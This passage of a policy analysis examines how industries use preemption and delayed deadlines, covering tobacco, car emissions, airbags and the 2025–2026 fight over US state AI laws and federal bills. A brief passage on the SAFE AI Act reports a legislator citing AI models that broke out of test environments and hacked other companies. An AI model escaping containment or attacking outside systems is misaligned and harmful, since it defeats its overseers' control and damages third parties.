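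Publicly, and usually through other organizations, the industry argued that businesses in different towns needed a "level playing field." A restaurant owner could sincerely worry about losing smokers to the next town, but a strict statewide ban would have solved that problem as well as a weak one would. Many states instead combined preemption with weak restrictions and numerous exemptions.

### What happened where states preempted local rules

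*The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions on Public Health* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) compared the 18 states that preempted local smoking rules at the end of 2001 with the rest of the country. The study used a database of local ordinances and a large Census Bureau survey about smoking.

| Measure, 2001 | States with preemption | Other states and D.C. |
| --- | --- | --- |
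| Average number of local smoking ordinances | 34.8 | 80.8 |
| Indoor workers with a smoke-free workplace | 69.1% | 72.4% |
| Current smokers who favored indoor smoking bans | 35.6% | 44.1% |

The difference in ordinances was not statistically significant, because the numbers varied widely between states. California had 706 and Massachusetts had 471. Excluding those two, the average in states without preemption would have been about 48. Some states with preemption also let towns keep existing rules, which is partly why North Carolina still had 193.

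The difference in worker protection was not quite statistically significant after adjustment for tobacco taxes, region, the strength of state smoking laws and several other factors. It was also small, at 3.3 percent, though in a state with two million indoor workers that is 66,000 people. Preemption probably mattered less in workplaces because many employers had banned smoking themselves, and the survey counted those bans too.

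The difference in smokers' opinions was significant. Mowery and colleagues suggest that smokers become more willing to accept a local ban after debating it and living with it. If so, preemption would weaken support for future rules as well as block current ones. But the study looked at a single point in time, so the relationship could run the other way. States where smokers disliked bans may have been more willing to pass preemption.

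An Oregon study that Mowery and colleagues cite comes closer to showing harm. Oregon preempted new local smoking rules but let some towns keep their existing, stricter ones. Nonsmoking bar and restaurant workers had higher levels of a tobacco-specific carcinogen in their bodies in towns without the stricter rules than in towns that kept them. The towns may have differed in other ways, but they were all subject to the same state law and tobacco taxes.

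### How long preemption lasted

When Crosbie and Schmidt wrote, states had fully repealed 10 of the 25 state laws that preempted smoke-free rules, after an average of 11 years. This average understates how long preemption lasts because it excludes the 15 laws not fully repealed. If those 15 had already been in force for an average of 25 years, the average for all 25 would have been more than 19 years.

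A preemptive law can be valuable to a company even if it lasts only 11 years. In the earlier example of a rule costing $1 billion a year, a three-year lawsuit was worth about $2.7 billion. At the same 8 percent discount rate, a preemptive law that prevented those costs for 11 years would be worth about $7.3 billion. Philip Morris wanted to stop local rules permanently, but in the ten states that repealed their preemptive laws, the industry only delayed them.

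Repeal progressed unevenly. From the end of 2000 to the end of 2010, the number of states preempting local smoking rules fell from 18 to 12, partly because courts overturned or reinterpreted some of the laws. The number preempting local limits on tobacco advertising stayed at 18, while the number preempting local rules on young people's access to tobacco rose from 21 to 22. The CDC noted that by the time health groups learned they could get preemption repealed, towns had become less active on advertising and youth access. A law that delays local rules can therefore stay in place after the campaign for those rules has faded.

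Colorado blocked local tobacco rules for decades, until it repealed its preemption law in 2019. By 2022, voters there had passed at least nine local measures to raise tobacco taxes, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Better tobacco control policy starts locally* (2022). The law had apparently kept many towns from passing rules they wanted. *Preemption in State Tobacco Minimum Legal Sales Age Laws in the US* (Dobbs, Chadwich and colleagues, 2023) found that other states have recently added more preemption.

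### California's exception for car emissions

Carmakers also wanted a single national law to override state laws, but the one Congress passed set a federal standard and made an exception for California. California had issued the first US limits on car emissions in the early 1960s to reduce smog in Los Angeles. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a historical study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that manufacturers opposed the limits and then argued that California was a special case that other states didn't need to follow. They called for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own.

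Congress authorized federal vehicle emission standards in 1965 and overrode the standards of every state except California in 1967. It had first leaned towards preempting all 50 states. California's members of Congress won the exception because of the state's severe pollution and its early work on the problem, according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

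California may set its own vehicle emission standards if it gets a waiver from the EPA, which must grant one unless certain disqualifying conditions apply. By 2025 the state had received more than 100 waivers, according to *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Another section of the Clean Air Act lets other states copy a California standard (Holland & Knight, 2026), but they can't write their own. Carmakers therefore have to meet at most two sets of standards, and states can still choose stricter rules than the federal ones.

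The exception let California test rules that later spread. The state's early limits became the basis for the federal ones, although Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act* notes that its first program had many problems and achieved less than supporters had hoped. In 1973 the head of the EPA approved tougher standards for California, starting with the 1975 model year. Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* reports that the EPA expected this to keep manufacturers working on catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, while limiting the risks of introducing them nationwide. The converters are now standard around the world. Manufacturers had good reason to meet California's standards because the state was the largest car market in the country, and a small state might have had much less influence.

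The waiver requirement also lets the federal government delay. In December 2005, California asked for permission to limit cars' greenhouse gas emissions. The EPA refused in March 2008, reconsidered after Barack Obama became president, and granted the waiver in 2009 (EPA, 2009). The federal standards adopted under Obama later matched California's, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues 50-year struggle*.

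California's power is now in dispute. In May 2025 Congress canceled three waivers using the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal a federal regulation by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. As a result, the state lost its authority to ban sales of new gasoline cars from 2035. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules. In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one from 2009.

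California sued, arguing that the act doesn't apply because a waiver is not a regulation. Judge Beryl Howell agreed that the EPA had probably acted unlawfully and blocked the move on September 2 (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). The administration appealed. By November the Senate had effectively run out of time to vote on the four waivers (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). A separate lawsuit over the 2025 repeal was still pending.

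Sixteen other states have adopted at least some of California's rules, according to *Vehicle emissions fight score update* (Dow, 2026), so the dispute over California's waivers affects much of the country. The federal government has also loosened its own rules to help carmakers sell more gasoline cars. In 1967, California's exception mainly allowed it to go further than a new federal standard. The exception now also keeps stricter limits in place in some states when the federal government weakens its own, and Congress would remove that protection by canceling the waivers.

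### The case for one national rule

The tobacco campaign doesn't prove that uniform law is bad, because differing state laws can be expensive to obey. If each state's version of a rule costs a company $2 million a year, 50 versions cost $100 million, which a small company may be unable to afford. A company can avoid much of this expense by following the strictest version everywhere if the versions differ only in strictness. But if one state requires a warning that another forbids, no single package can comply with both laws.

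One state's rule can also burden people who have no vote there. Vermont has about 0.2 percent of the US population, but a food company that doesn't want to print separate packages might change its labels everywhere to satisfy Vermont. Pollution that blows across a border creates the opposite problem, because the state that causes it may have little reason to stop it. A federal floor would help with the pollution while letting states go further. But companies would still have to follow different state rules above the floor, which is why they ask for a ceiling.

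National regulators can also build expertise that most states can't afford, as the FDA has done for drugs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for reactors.

Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that to justify preemption, an industry should form a truly national market, in which the savings from producing for everyone outweigh the benefits of local choice. Differences between state laws are not enough on their own. The car industry fits this description well, since a factory builds the same model for customers across the country. The case for preempting smoking rules is weak because a restaurant operates in one place, and even a national chain can easily provide ashtrays in one town and not in another. By the same reasoning, Fu and Phillips-Robins find a stronger case for federal rules on developing AI models than on uses such as screening mortgage applications.

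When towns try different rules, companies may spend more on compliance, but everyone can learn which rules work. This matters most when a product is new and nobody knows much about it, and less once many places have tried the same approach. Fu and Phillips-Robins think the best time for Congress to preempt is after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they become deeply entrenched.

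### What Congress supplied in return

Fu and Phillips-Robins found that over the past century, Congress usually replaced state laws on new technologies with a federal rule. These federal rules varied greatly in strength.

| Subject | What states could no longer do | What Congress provided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airspace, 1958 | Regulate the use of airspace | A federal agency with uniform safety rules |
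| Car emissions, 1967 | Set limits for new cars, except in California | Federal limits from the 1968 model year |
| Airline business, 1978 | Regulate fares, routes or services | Less federal regulation than before |
| Nutrition labels, 1990 | Require different labels | Tough federal rules that states could enforce |
| Labels on genetically modified food, 2016 | Require their own labels | A far weaker federal labeling standard |

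Congress acted on airspace after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft that followed separate flight rules. Food manufacturers asked for preemption on nutrition labels because many states were considering different requirements. State leaders feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, so Congress won enough support by writing demanding rules and letting the states enforce them.

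The law on genetically modified food was more favorable to industry. Vermont's labeling requirement had been in force for less than a month when Obama signed the federal law that overrode it. No other state's requirement was in force, though about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins defend federal action partly because experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk. That is a reasonable objection to Vermont's rule, but federal labels did not become mandatory until January 2022, almost five and a half years after states lost the power to require their own.

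These cases are examples of what Congress has done, but Fu and Phillips-Robins did not systematically count every preemptive law. They do note that, under Supreme Court precedent, Congress can't forbid states to legislate on a subject unless it also regulates private conduct there. This requirement doesn't guarantee strong federal rules, because the Court treated the 1978 airline law as valid even though it mainly protected airlines' freedom to set fares and routes. The Senate's defeat of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025 left a similar question open, because the proposal would have blocked most of those laws without a federal substitute.

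### Telling replacement from removal

Preemption replaces a rule only if the higher government's law requires companies to address the same harm. The 1967 car law did this. Eight states preempted local smoke-free rules without acting themselves, which JPHMP Direct's *The Consequences of Preemption on Population Health* calls "a form of deregulation." A state law full of exemptions only partly replaces the local rules.

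A weaker law can improve protection if it covers more people. Suppose strict local rules cover 40 percent of a state's population and halve the harm there, for a 20 percent reduction overall. A statewide law that reduces harm by 30 percent everywhere but bars stricter local rules would do more good at first. But if local rules would have spread to 80 percent of the population within ten years, they would eventually have reduced harm by 40 percent. A fair comparison therefore includes the rules that towns or states would probably have adopted later, although nobody can know exactly what those would have been.

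The timing of preemption also matters, because people can go unprotected for years if state rules end before an agency has written the federal standard. Companies would then gain from every delay in the rulemaking, even if they had sincerely wanted a national standard. Congress could prevent this gap and remove the incentive to delay by keeping state rules in force until companies have to obey the federal standard.

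The higher government can also leave a way to correct its mistakes. It can set a minimum standard that lower governments can exceed, allow an exception like California's, or let states enforce the common rule if the federal agency doesn't. It can make the preemption temporary. Montana and Rhode Island both preempted local smoking rules in the 2000s, but their laws had expiry dates, so towns regained their powers without winning a repeal.

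## The contest over US state AI laws

An AI company that defeats a bill in one US state may face a similar one in the next, as cigarette makers did from town to town. Congress could prevent this by overriding state AI laws. Between May 2025 and September 2026, the White House and members of Congress tried at least seven times to bring about such an override. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026, and some members were writing bills that would let states keep stricter rules.

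### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first state law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It requires large developers to publish, and update every year, a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and risk assessments, according to the research institute Brookings.

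New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul's changes removed that ban.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governor signed it | September 2025 | December 2025 |
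| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

Illinois has since passed a third law, SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York cannot use their laws to stop a company from releasing a model, and the paperwork costs little compared with training a model. The companies had more to lose from laws that states might pass next.

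### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate. Republicans were using a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, but only if every provision mainly concerns money, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new money for broadband and AI infrastructure would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

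The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed it in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument" because AI was changing too fast for a ten-year ban. He wanted a federal transparency law instead. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, also asked Congress to drop the moratorium.

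Cruz then agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws protecting children. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within a day or so, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The moratorium had more support than that margin suggests, because its supporters had little to gain from a losing vote once the deal had collapsed. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

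### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The tobacco industry had used the same method, attaching preemption to bills that health groups wanted. President Trump called for a single federal standard, but the leaders never published an agreed text for one. In early December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that the defense bill would not include preemption and that Republicans would look for another way to pass it.

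On December 11, Trump signed an executive order to pressure states over their AI laws. He could not override those laws by order, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can do that. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose their share of roughly $20 billion in broadband grants left over after states had paid for their networks. The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress.

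The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal preemption move since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Justice Department used the courts, for example by backing xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban, but that law is not about frontier models. SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. California was still working out how to implement it in November 2026, when Ziosi argued in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state's choices would influence AI policy elsewhere.

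### From removing state laws to replacing them

In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress set a "minimally burdensome" national standard for AI and create no new federal agency to regulate it. According to Biometric Update, states would have lost the power to regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon," but could still have enforced general laws against fraud and laws protecting children and consumers. Senator Blackburn proposed a more demanding bill, whose full title includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos." According to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, the bill would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users and carry out regular risk assessments.

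In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws on developing AI models for three years, but it offered much more in return than the moratorium had. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office, the draft would have turned the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into national standards, which state attorneys general could still enforce. Large developers would also have had to hire licensed outside organizations to check their safety measures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, would have received up to $100 million a year, almost seven times its current $15 million.

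The draft would have removed other state laws without an equivalent replacement, including California's law on disclosing training data, which xAI had failed to get a court to suspend. Trahan's office objected that the disclosure law applies to developers of any size, including small open-source projects. The draft would also have overridden part of a California law that requires companies to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video, and called for a federal agency to write voluntary standards instead.

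Safety groups objected to the draft for different reasons. One said it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written. The institute wanted narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

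On July 21 Trahan and Obernolte introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which moved in that direction. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), it would have barred new state requirements for developers in only three areas: catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying a halt, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

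The FRONTIER Act would therefore have given the public more protection than the state laws did in 2026. Its main drawback was that it would have barred states from going further. Some details depended on rules that the Commerce Department was supposed to write within 180 days. By comparison, OSHA has averaged 39 months from proposal to final rule, which is longer than the three-year preemption period in the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the July bill for preempting state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

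Senators were working on a separate draft by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The draft had not become law by December. Within 16 months, preemption proposals had gone from including no federal rules to giving the federal government power to keep models off the market.

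### The case for a national AI standard

Supporters of a national standard reasonably argued that a company trains a model once for the whole country and cannot easily build one version for Illinois and another for Texas. Fu and Phillips-Robins found the case for federal rules stronger for AI development than for AI uses, and the June draft roughly followed that division. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said in a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office that he supported the FRONTIER Act because it would set "clear, uniform" standards instead of leaving each state to set its own.

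A federal agency can afford more experts than most states, use classified information about weapons, and order a nationwide halt. National security is also part of the argument for federal regulation, since state regulators have no role in defending against foreign hackers.

The claim that conflicting laws already place a heavy burden on frontier developers is the weaker part of the argument. The three frontier laws are much alike, partly because Hochul copied California's approach. A company that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, and the most urgent ones within 24, would generally meet both California's and New York's deadlines. State laws on uses of AI such as deepfakes, chatbots and hiring software vary much more, but the June draft would have left most of them in place.

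These similarities could disappear as more states legislate. A federal law could prevent this by setting a ceiling on state rules. Alternatively, it could treat companies that follow federal rules as complying with any state rule that is no stricter. That would spare companies duplicate paperwork and still let states act on dangers that Congress had missed.

### Where the AI companies stood

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to protect companies from state AI laws if they voluntarily worked with the federal government. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also favored federal preemption. Anthropic opposed the moratorium and endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, though it said it preferred a federal law. Elon Musk had supported a stricter California bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed, but his company xAI has since challenged several state AI laws in court.

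Anthropic later also supported some preemption. In October 2026 *Politico* obtained a draft federal bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would override some state AI laws and require outside evaluators to assess developers' models. Developers could pay these evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

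The figures resemble those in SB 53, but California uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government may intervene. Under the draft, a regulator that suspected a serious danger but could not show it was imminent would have to allow the model's release.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent, and that passing it could forestall stronger laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar limit, though, because its emergency orders would have been the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the draft reflected proposals it had promoted openly since June, but a company can sincerely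 want a national safety law and still write one that suits its business.

### Campaign money and the 2026 midterms

The companies and their investors also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a campaign group that supports candidates who favor light national regulation of AI. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. These figures are from early in the campaign and leave out later donations.

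Companies also lobby between elections. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, but that total covers every subject it lobbied on, from children's safety to taxes, so it is a poor measure of the company's effort on preemption.

The size of the donations suggests that the donors probably wanted mainly to prevent stricter state laws that had not yet passed, or to influence other federal policies, rather than to override the existing frontier laws. If the existing laws cost each of five large developers $10 million a year, overriding them for three years would be worth about $130 million to all five together, at an 8 percent discount rate. A group that spent $125 million on that alone would need to be almost certain of success to expect to break even.

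Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. An attack like this can discourage legislators in other states from sponsoring AI bills, because they can see that they might be targeted too. It can also make the sponsor better known, and Bores used the group's opposition to raise money.

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. But it added that AI did not seem to have decided how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures. A group that backed more Democrats would have looked successful whatever its views on AI. Campaign groups can also improve their record by backing candidates who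 would win anyway.

The results are therefore poor evidence that voters punished candidates for opposing AI rules, though they do suggest that $125 million did not buy the industry a friendly Congress. Industry donors may decide to spend more, and Transformer expects AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed the 2026 total.

### Bills that keep stronger state laws

The leading House proposals changed two weeks after the election. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and they released draft text on December 2. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said the proposal would leave room for Utah and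 other states to set their own safeguards.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced around the same time. All three would leave stronger state laws in place, create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
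- **The MONITOR Act** would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act** would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would also let CAISI limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities.

The election was probably not the only reason for the change. Jacobs and Beyer both pointed to recent incidents, and Jacobs mentioned models that had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. The administration's own policy had also changed. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act in effect formalizes how the Trump administration already handled new models, and report that a White House group called the SI Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

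Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its requirements would not begin until July 2028. But the bill would leave state laws in place, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act would still apply during the wait. Companies would therefore gain less from the delay than under a bill that ended state rules at once.

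It may also make a federal law harder to pass. Industry often accepts demanding national rules in exchange for relief from state ones, as food manufacturers did with nutrition labels in 1990. Companies that get no relief have less reason to support a bill. Obernolte was not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act by early December, and Maloy was the only Republican backing any of the three bills. Bills that Congress does not pass by early January lapse and must be reintroduced. Even with a Democratic majority, their supporters would need some Republican votes to reach the 60 usually required in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

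### Whether the threats slowed the states

States kept legislating despite the attempts at preemption. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and SB 53 took effect on its original date. Illinois passed its frontier law the next spring, around the time Minnesota enacted its nudification ban. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Trump warned them not to.

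This doesn't rule out an effect on individual states, and there is good evidence of pressure in at least one. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill in early 2026 that would have required AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. Axios reported that the White House had told state senate leaders it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Utah's 45-day session ended without the bill becoming law. It is less certain that the pressure stopped the bill, because many bills fail in a session that short.

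Hochul's reasons for weakening the RAISE Act are less clear. She did so while Congress was debating preemption and the White House was preparing its order, so she may have wanted a law that was easier to defend. But technology companies had lobbied against the bill for months, and matching California's law was a sensible aim in itself.

The broader claim that threats to broadband funding discouraged many states remains mostly an assertion. A better test would check whether states with a lot of money at risk dropped more AI bills after December 2025 than states with little at risk. It would also have to examine what the bills required, not just how many passed, since a state might respond to a threat by passing a weaker law. Pending federal bills, however, could have encouraged some legislators to act before Congress took away their power to do so.

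The delay may have been greater in Congress, which spent 19 months arguing about state AI laws without passing a safety law for frontier models. Preemption was one obstacle among several, and some of its supporters clearly wanted strong federal rules. The 2025 moratorium is the best candidate for strategic delay, because it would have postponed state rules for ten years and put nothing in their place. But no internal company document has surfaced showing that its backers valued delay for its own sake, as Philip Morris's documents showed for tobacco. Some backers may have believed that AI would do more good with fewer rules.

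## Postponing laws that have already passed

An industry that fails to stop a law can still try to postpone the compliance deadline. This is often easier than repeal, because a legislator who would never vote to repeal a safety law may vote to give companies another year.

After most laws pass, agencies still have to write detailed rules and guidance, and standards bodies have to agree on how to test products. If any of this runs late, companies can say, often truthfully, that they don't yet know how to comply. Legislators may also amend the law before it takes effect, so companies have a reason not to spend money on duties that may disappear.

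Expecting a law to be postponed can help bring the postponement about. Suppose preparing for a law costs a company $10 million if it starts now, or $15 million if it waits and has to rush. Waiting is cheaper on average if the chance that the legislature will drop the requirement is more than one in three. If most companies reason this way, few will be ready as the date approaches, and legislators will face an industry that really can't comply in time.

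### Automatic crash protection in US cars

In 1967 the US Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all new cars, but too few people wore them. In 1969 the department proposed requiring devices that protect people without any effort on their part, such as airbags and automatic seatbelts, which are attached to the door and move into place when it closes. By 1983 it had published about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject, according to Justice Byron White's Supreme Court opinion on the rule, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983).

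| Decision | When the first cars had to comply |
| --- | --- |
| 1972: the department requires automatic protection | August 1975 |
| 1975: it extends the deadline | August 1976 |
| 1976: it suspends the requirement | No date |
| 1977: it issues a new requirement | September 1981 |
| April 1981: it extends the deadline | September 1982 |
| Later in 1981: it withdraws the requirement | No date |
| 1984: it issues the final version | September 1986 |

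The early postponements had several causes. Chrysler sued, and in 1972 an appeals court upheld the requirement but rejected part of its testing procedure. Until the 1975 deadline, carmakers could install ordinary belts with an interlock that kept the car from starting unless people buckled up. Most chose the interlock, and drivers hated it. In 1974 Congress barred the department from requiring it and gave itself a veto over any future rule requiring more than seatbelts. Two years later, Transportation Secretary William Coleman found automatic protection feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. He proposed first trying automatic protection in up to 500,000 cars.

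His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and issued a new rule that would have covered all new cars by the 1984 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car safety agency, estimated that automatic protection could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. But in February 1981, soon after Ronald Reagan became president, a new secretary reopened the rule because of the car industry's financial troubles. NHTSA delayed it in April and withdrew it later that year.

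NHTSA justified the withdrawal by pointing to the carmakers' plans. It had expected them to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but they now planned to use automatic belts in about 99 percent, and people could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency concluded that a rule costing about $1 billion might save few lives. The first automatic belts it approved could not be detached, but in 1974 it allowed detachable ones at a manufacturer's suggestion. That exception later became grounds for withdrawing the rule.

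Insurance companies, which pay for crash injuries, challenged the withdrawal. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily by not considering a rule that required airbags. White wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag and lost, and that it could not escape the rule by choosing a worse device. The court also found, by five votes to four, that NHTSA had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. According to a footnote in the opinion, drivers of one Volkswagen model used automatic belts 84 percent of the time and manual belts 34 percent. But the cars with automatic belts had an interlock, and their owners had chosen those belts.

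The decision means an agency needs good reasons to revoke a safety rule, just as it does to adopt one. But it didn't put the rule back into force. The court also said that NHTSA could have postponed the rule while it studied airbags, which leaves delay easier to defend than repeal. By the time of the decision, the withdrawal had probably interrupted the carmakers' preparations. In October 1982, NHTSA had told an appeals court that, based on what manufacturers said, they could not comply before September 1985.

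The final rule, issued in 1984, required automatic protection in 10 percent of 1987 models and in all cars by the 1990 model year, 14 years after the original deadline. Companies could still choose between airbags and automatic belts. In a government brief in *Geier v. American Honda*, Waxman, Ogden and colleagues wrote that the department had decided against requiring airbags in all cars because of their cost, a possible public backlash and the danger to children in small cars. They argued that a driver injured in a 1987 Honda could not sue over its lack of an airbag, because the rule had deliberately given manufacturers a choice. The Supreme Court agreed in 2000, so the compromise also protected carmakers from some injury lawsuits.

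The number of people who died because of the delay is hard to estimate. In 1980 NHTSA estimated that automatic protection would save 9,000 lives a year once every car had it. Each model year sold without it loses roughly one year of that benefit, spread over the life of those cars. All new cars had the protection about six model years later than Adams had planned, which would mean 54,000 more deaths. The true number was probably much lower, because people could have detached most of the planned belts and many more drivers wore ordinary belts by the late 1980s. If the real benefit was a tenth of NHTSA's estimate, the delay led to about 5,400 deaths.

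Carmakers fought the rule for years, but they did not cause every postponement. Drivers were angry about the interlock, which made Coleman's fear of a backlash reasonable. Still, the long fight kept the rule unfinished until an administration willing to drop it took office. An industry can therefore gain more from delay than extra years, because the rule may be dropped altogether.

### How Colorado's AI Act changed before it took effect

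Colorado passed the first broad US state law on AI discrimination and replaced it before any company had to comply. Governor Jared Polis signed the law, SB 24-205, on May 17, 2024. It covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending, and was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

Polis had doubts from the start. He wrote to legislators that a patchwork of state rules could discourage innovation, and he told reporters that the law's late effective date would leave "ample time" for improvements, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Technology groups called the bill rushed and vague, while consumer advocates thought its enforcement was too weak. In June 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, signed a letter promising to narrow the law and saying they were open to delaying it (State of Colorado, 2024).

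Legislators failed to agree on changes in their 2025 session. Polis called them back that August to consider four bills, but LexBlog reports that legislators, advocacy groups and a divided business lobby could not agree on any of them. Legislators instead postponed the law's start date to June 30, 2026. That fall a working group began drafting a replacement, which it delivered in March 2026.

xAI sued on April 9. It argued, among other things, that the ban on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to make their models express views the state preferred, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first challenge to a state AI law since Trump's executive order created a task force to bring them. On the same day, xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked the court to pause the case. A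 magistrate judge agreed on April 27.

Rodriguez and his co-sponsors introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its main duties begin on January 1, 2027, eleven months after the original date.

| | Old law, SB 24-205 | New law, SB 26-189 |
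| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care, risk-management programs and annual impact assessments | None of these, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Informing the state | Companies had to report to the attorney general | Companies keep records for three years |
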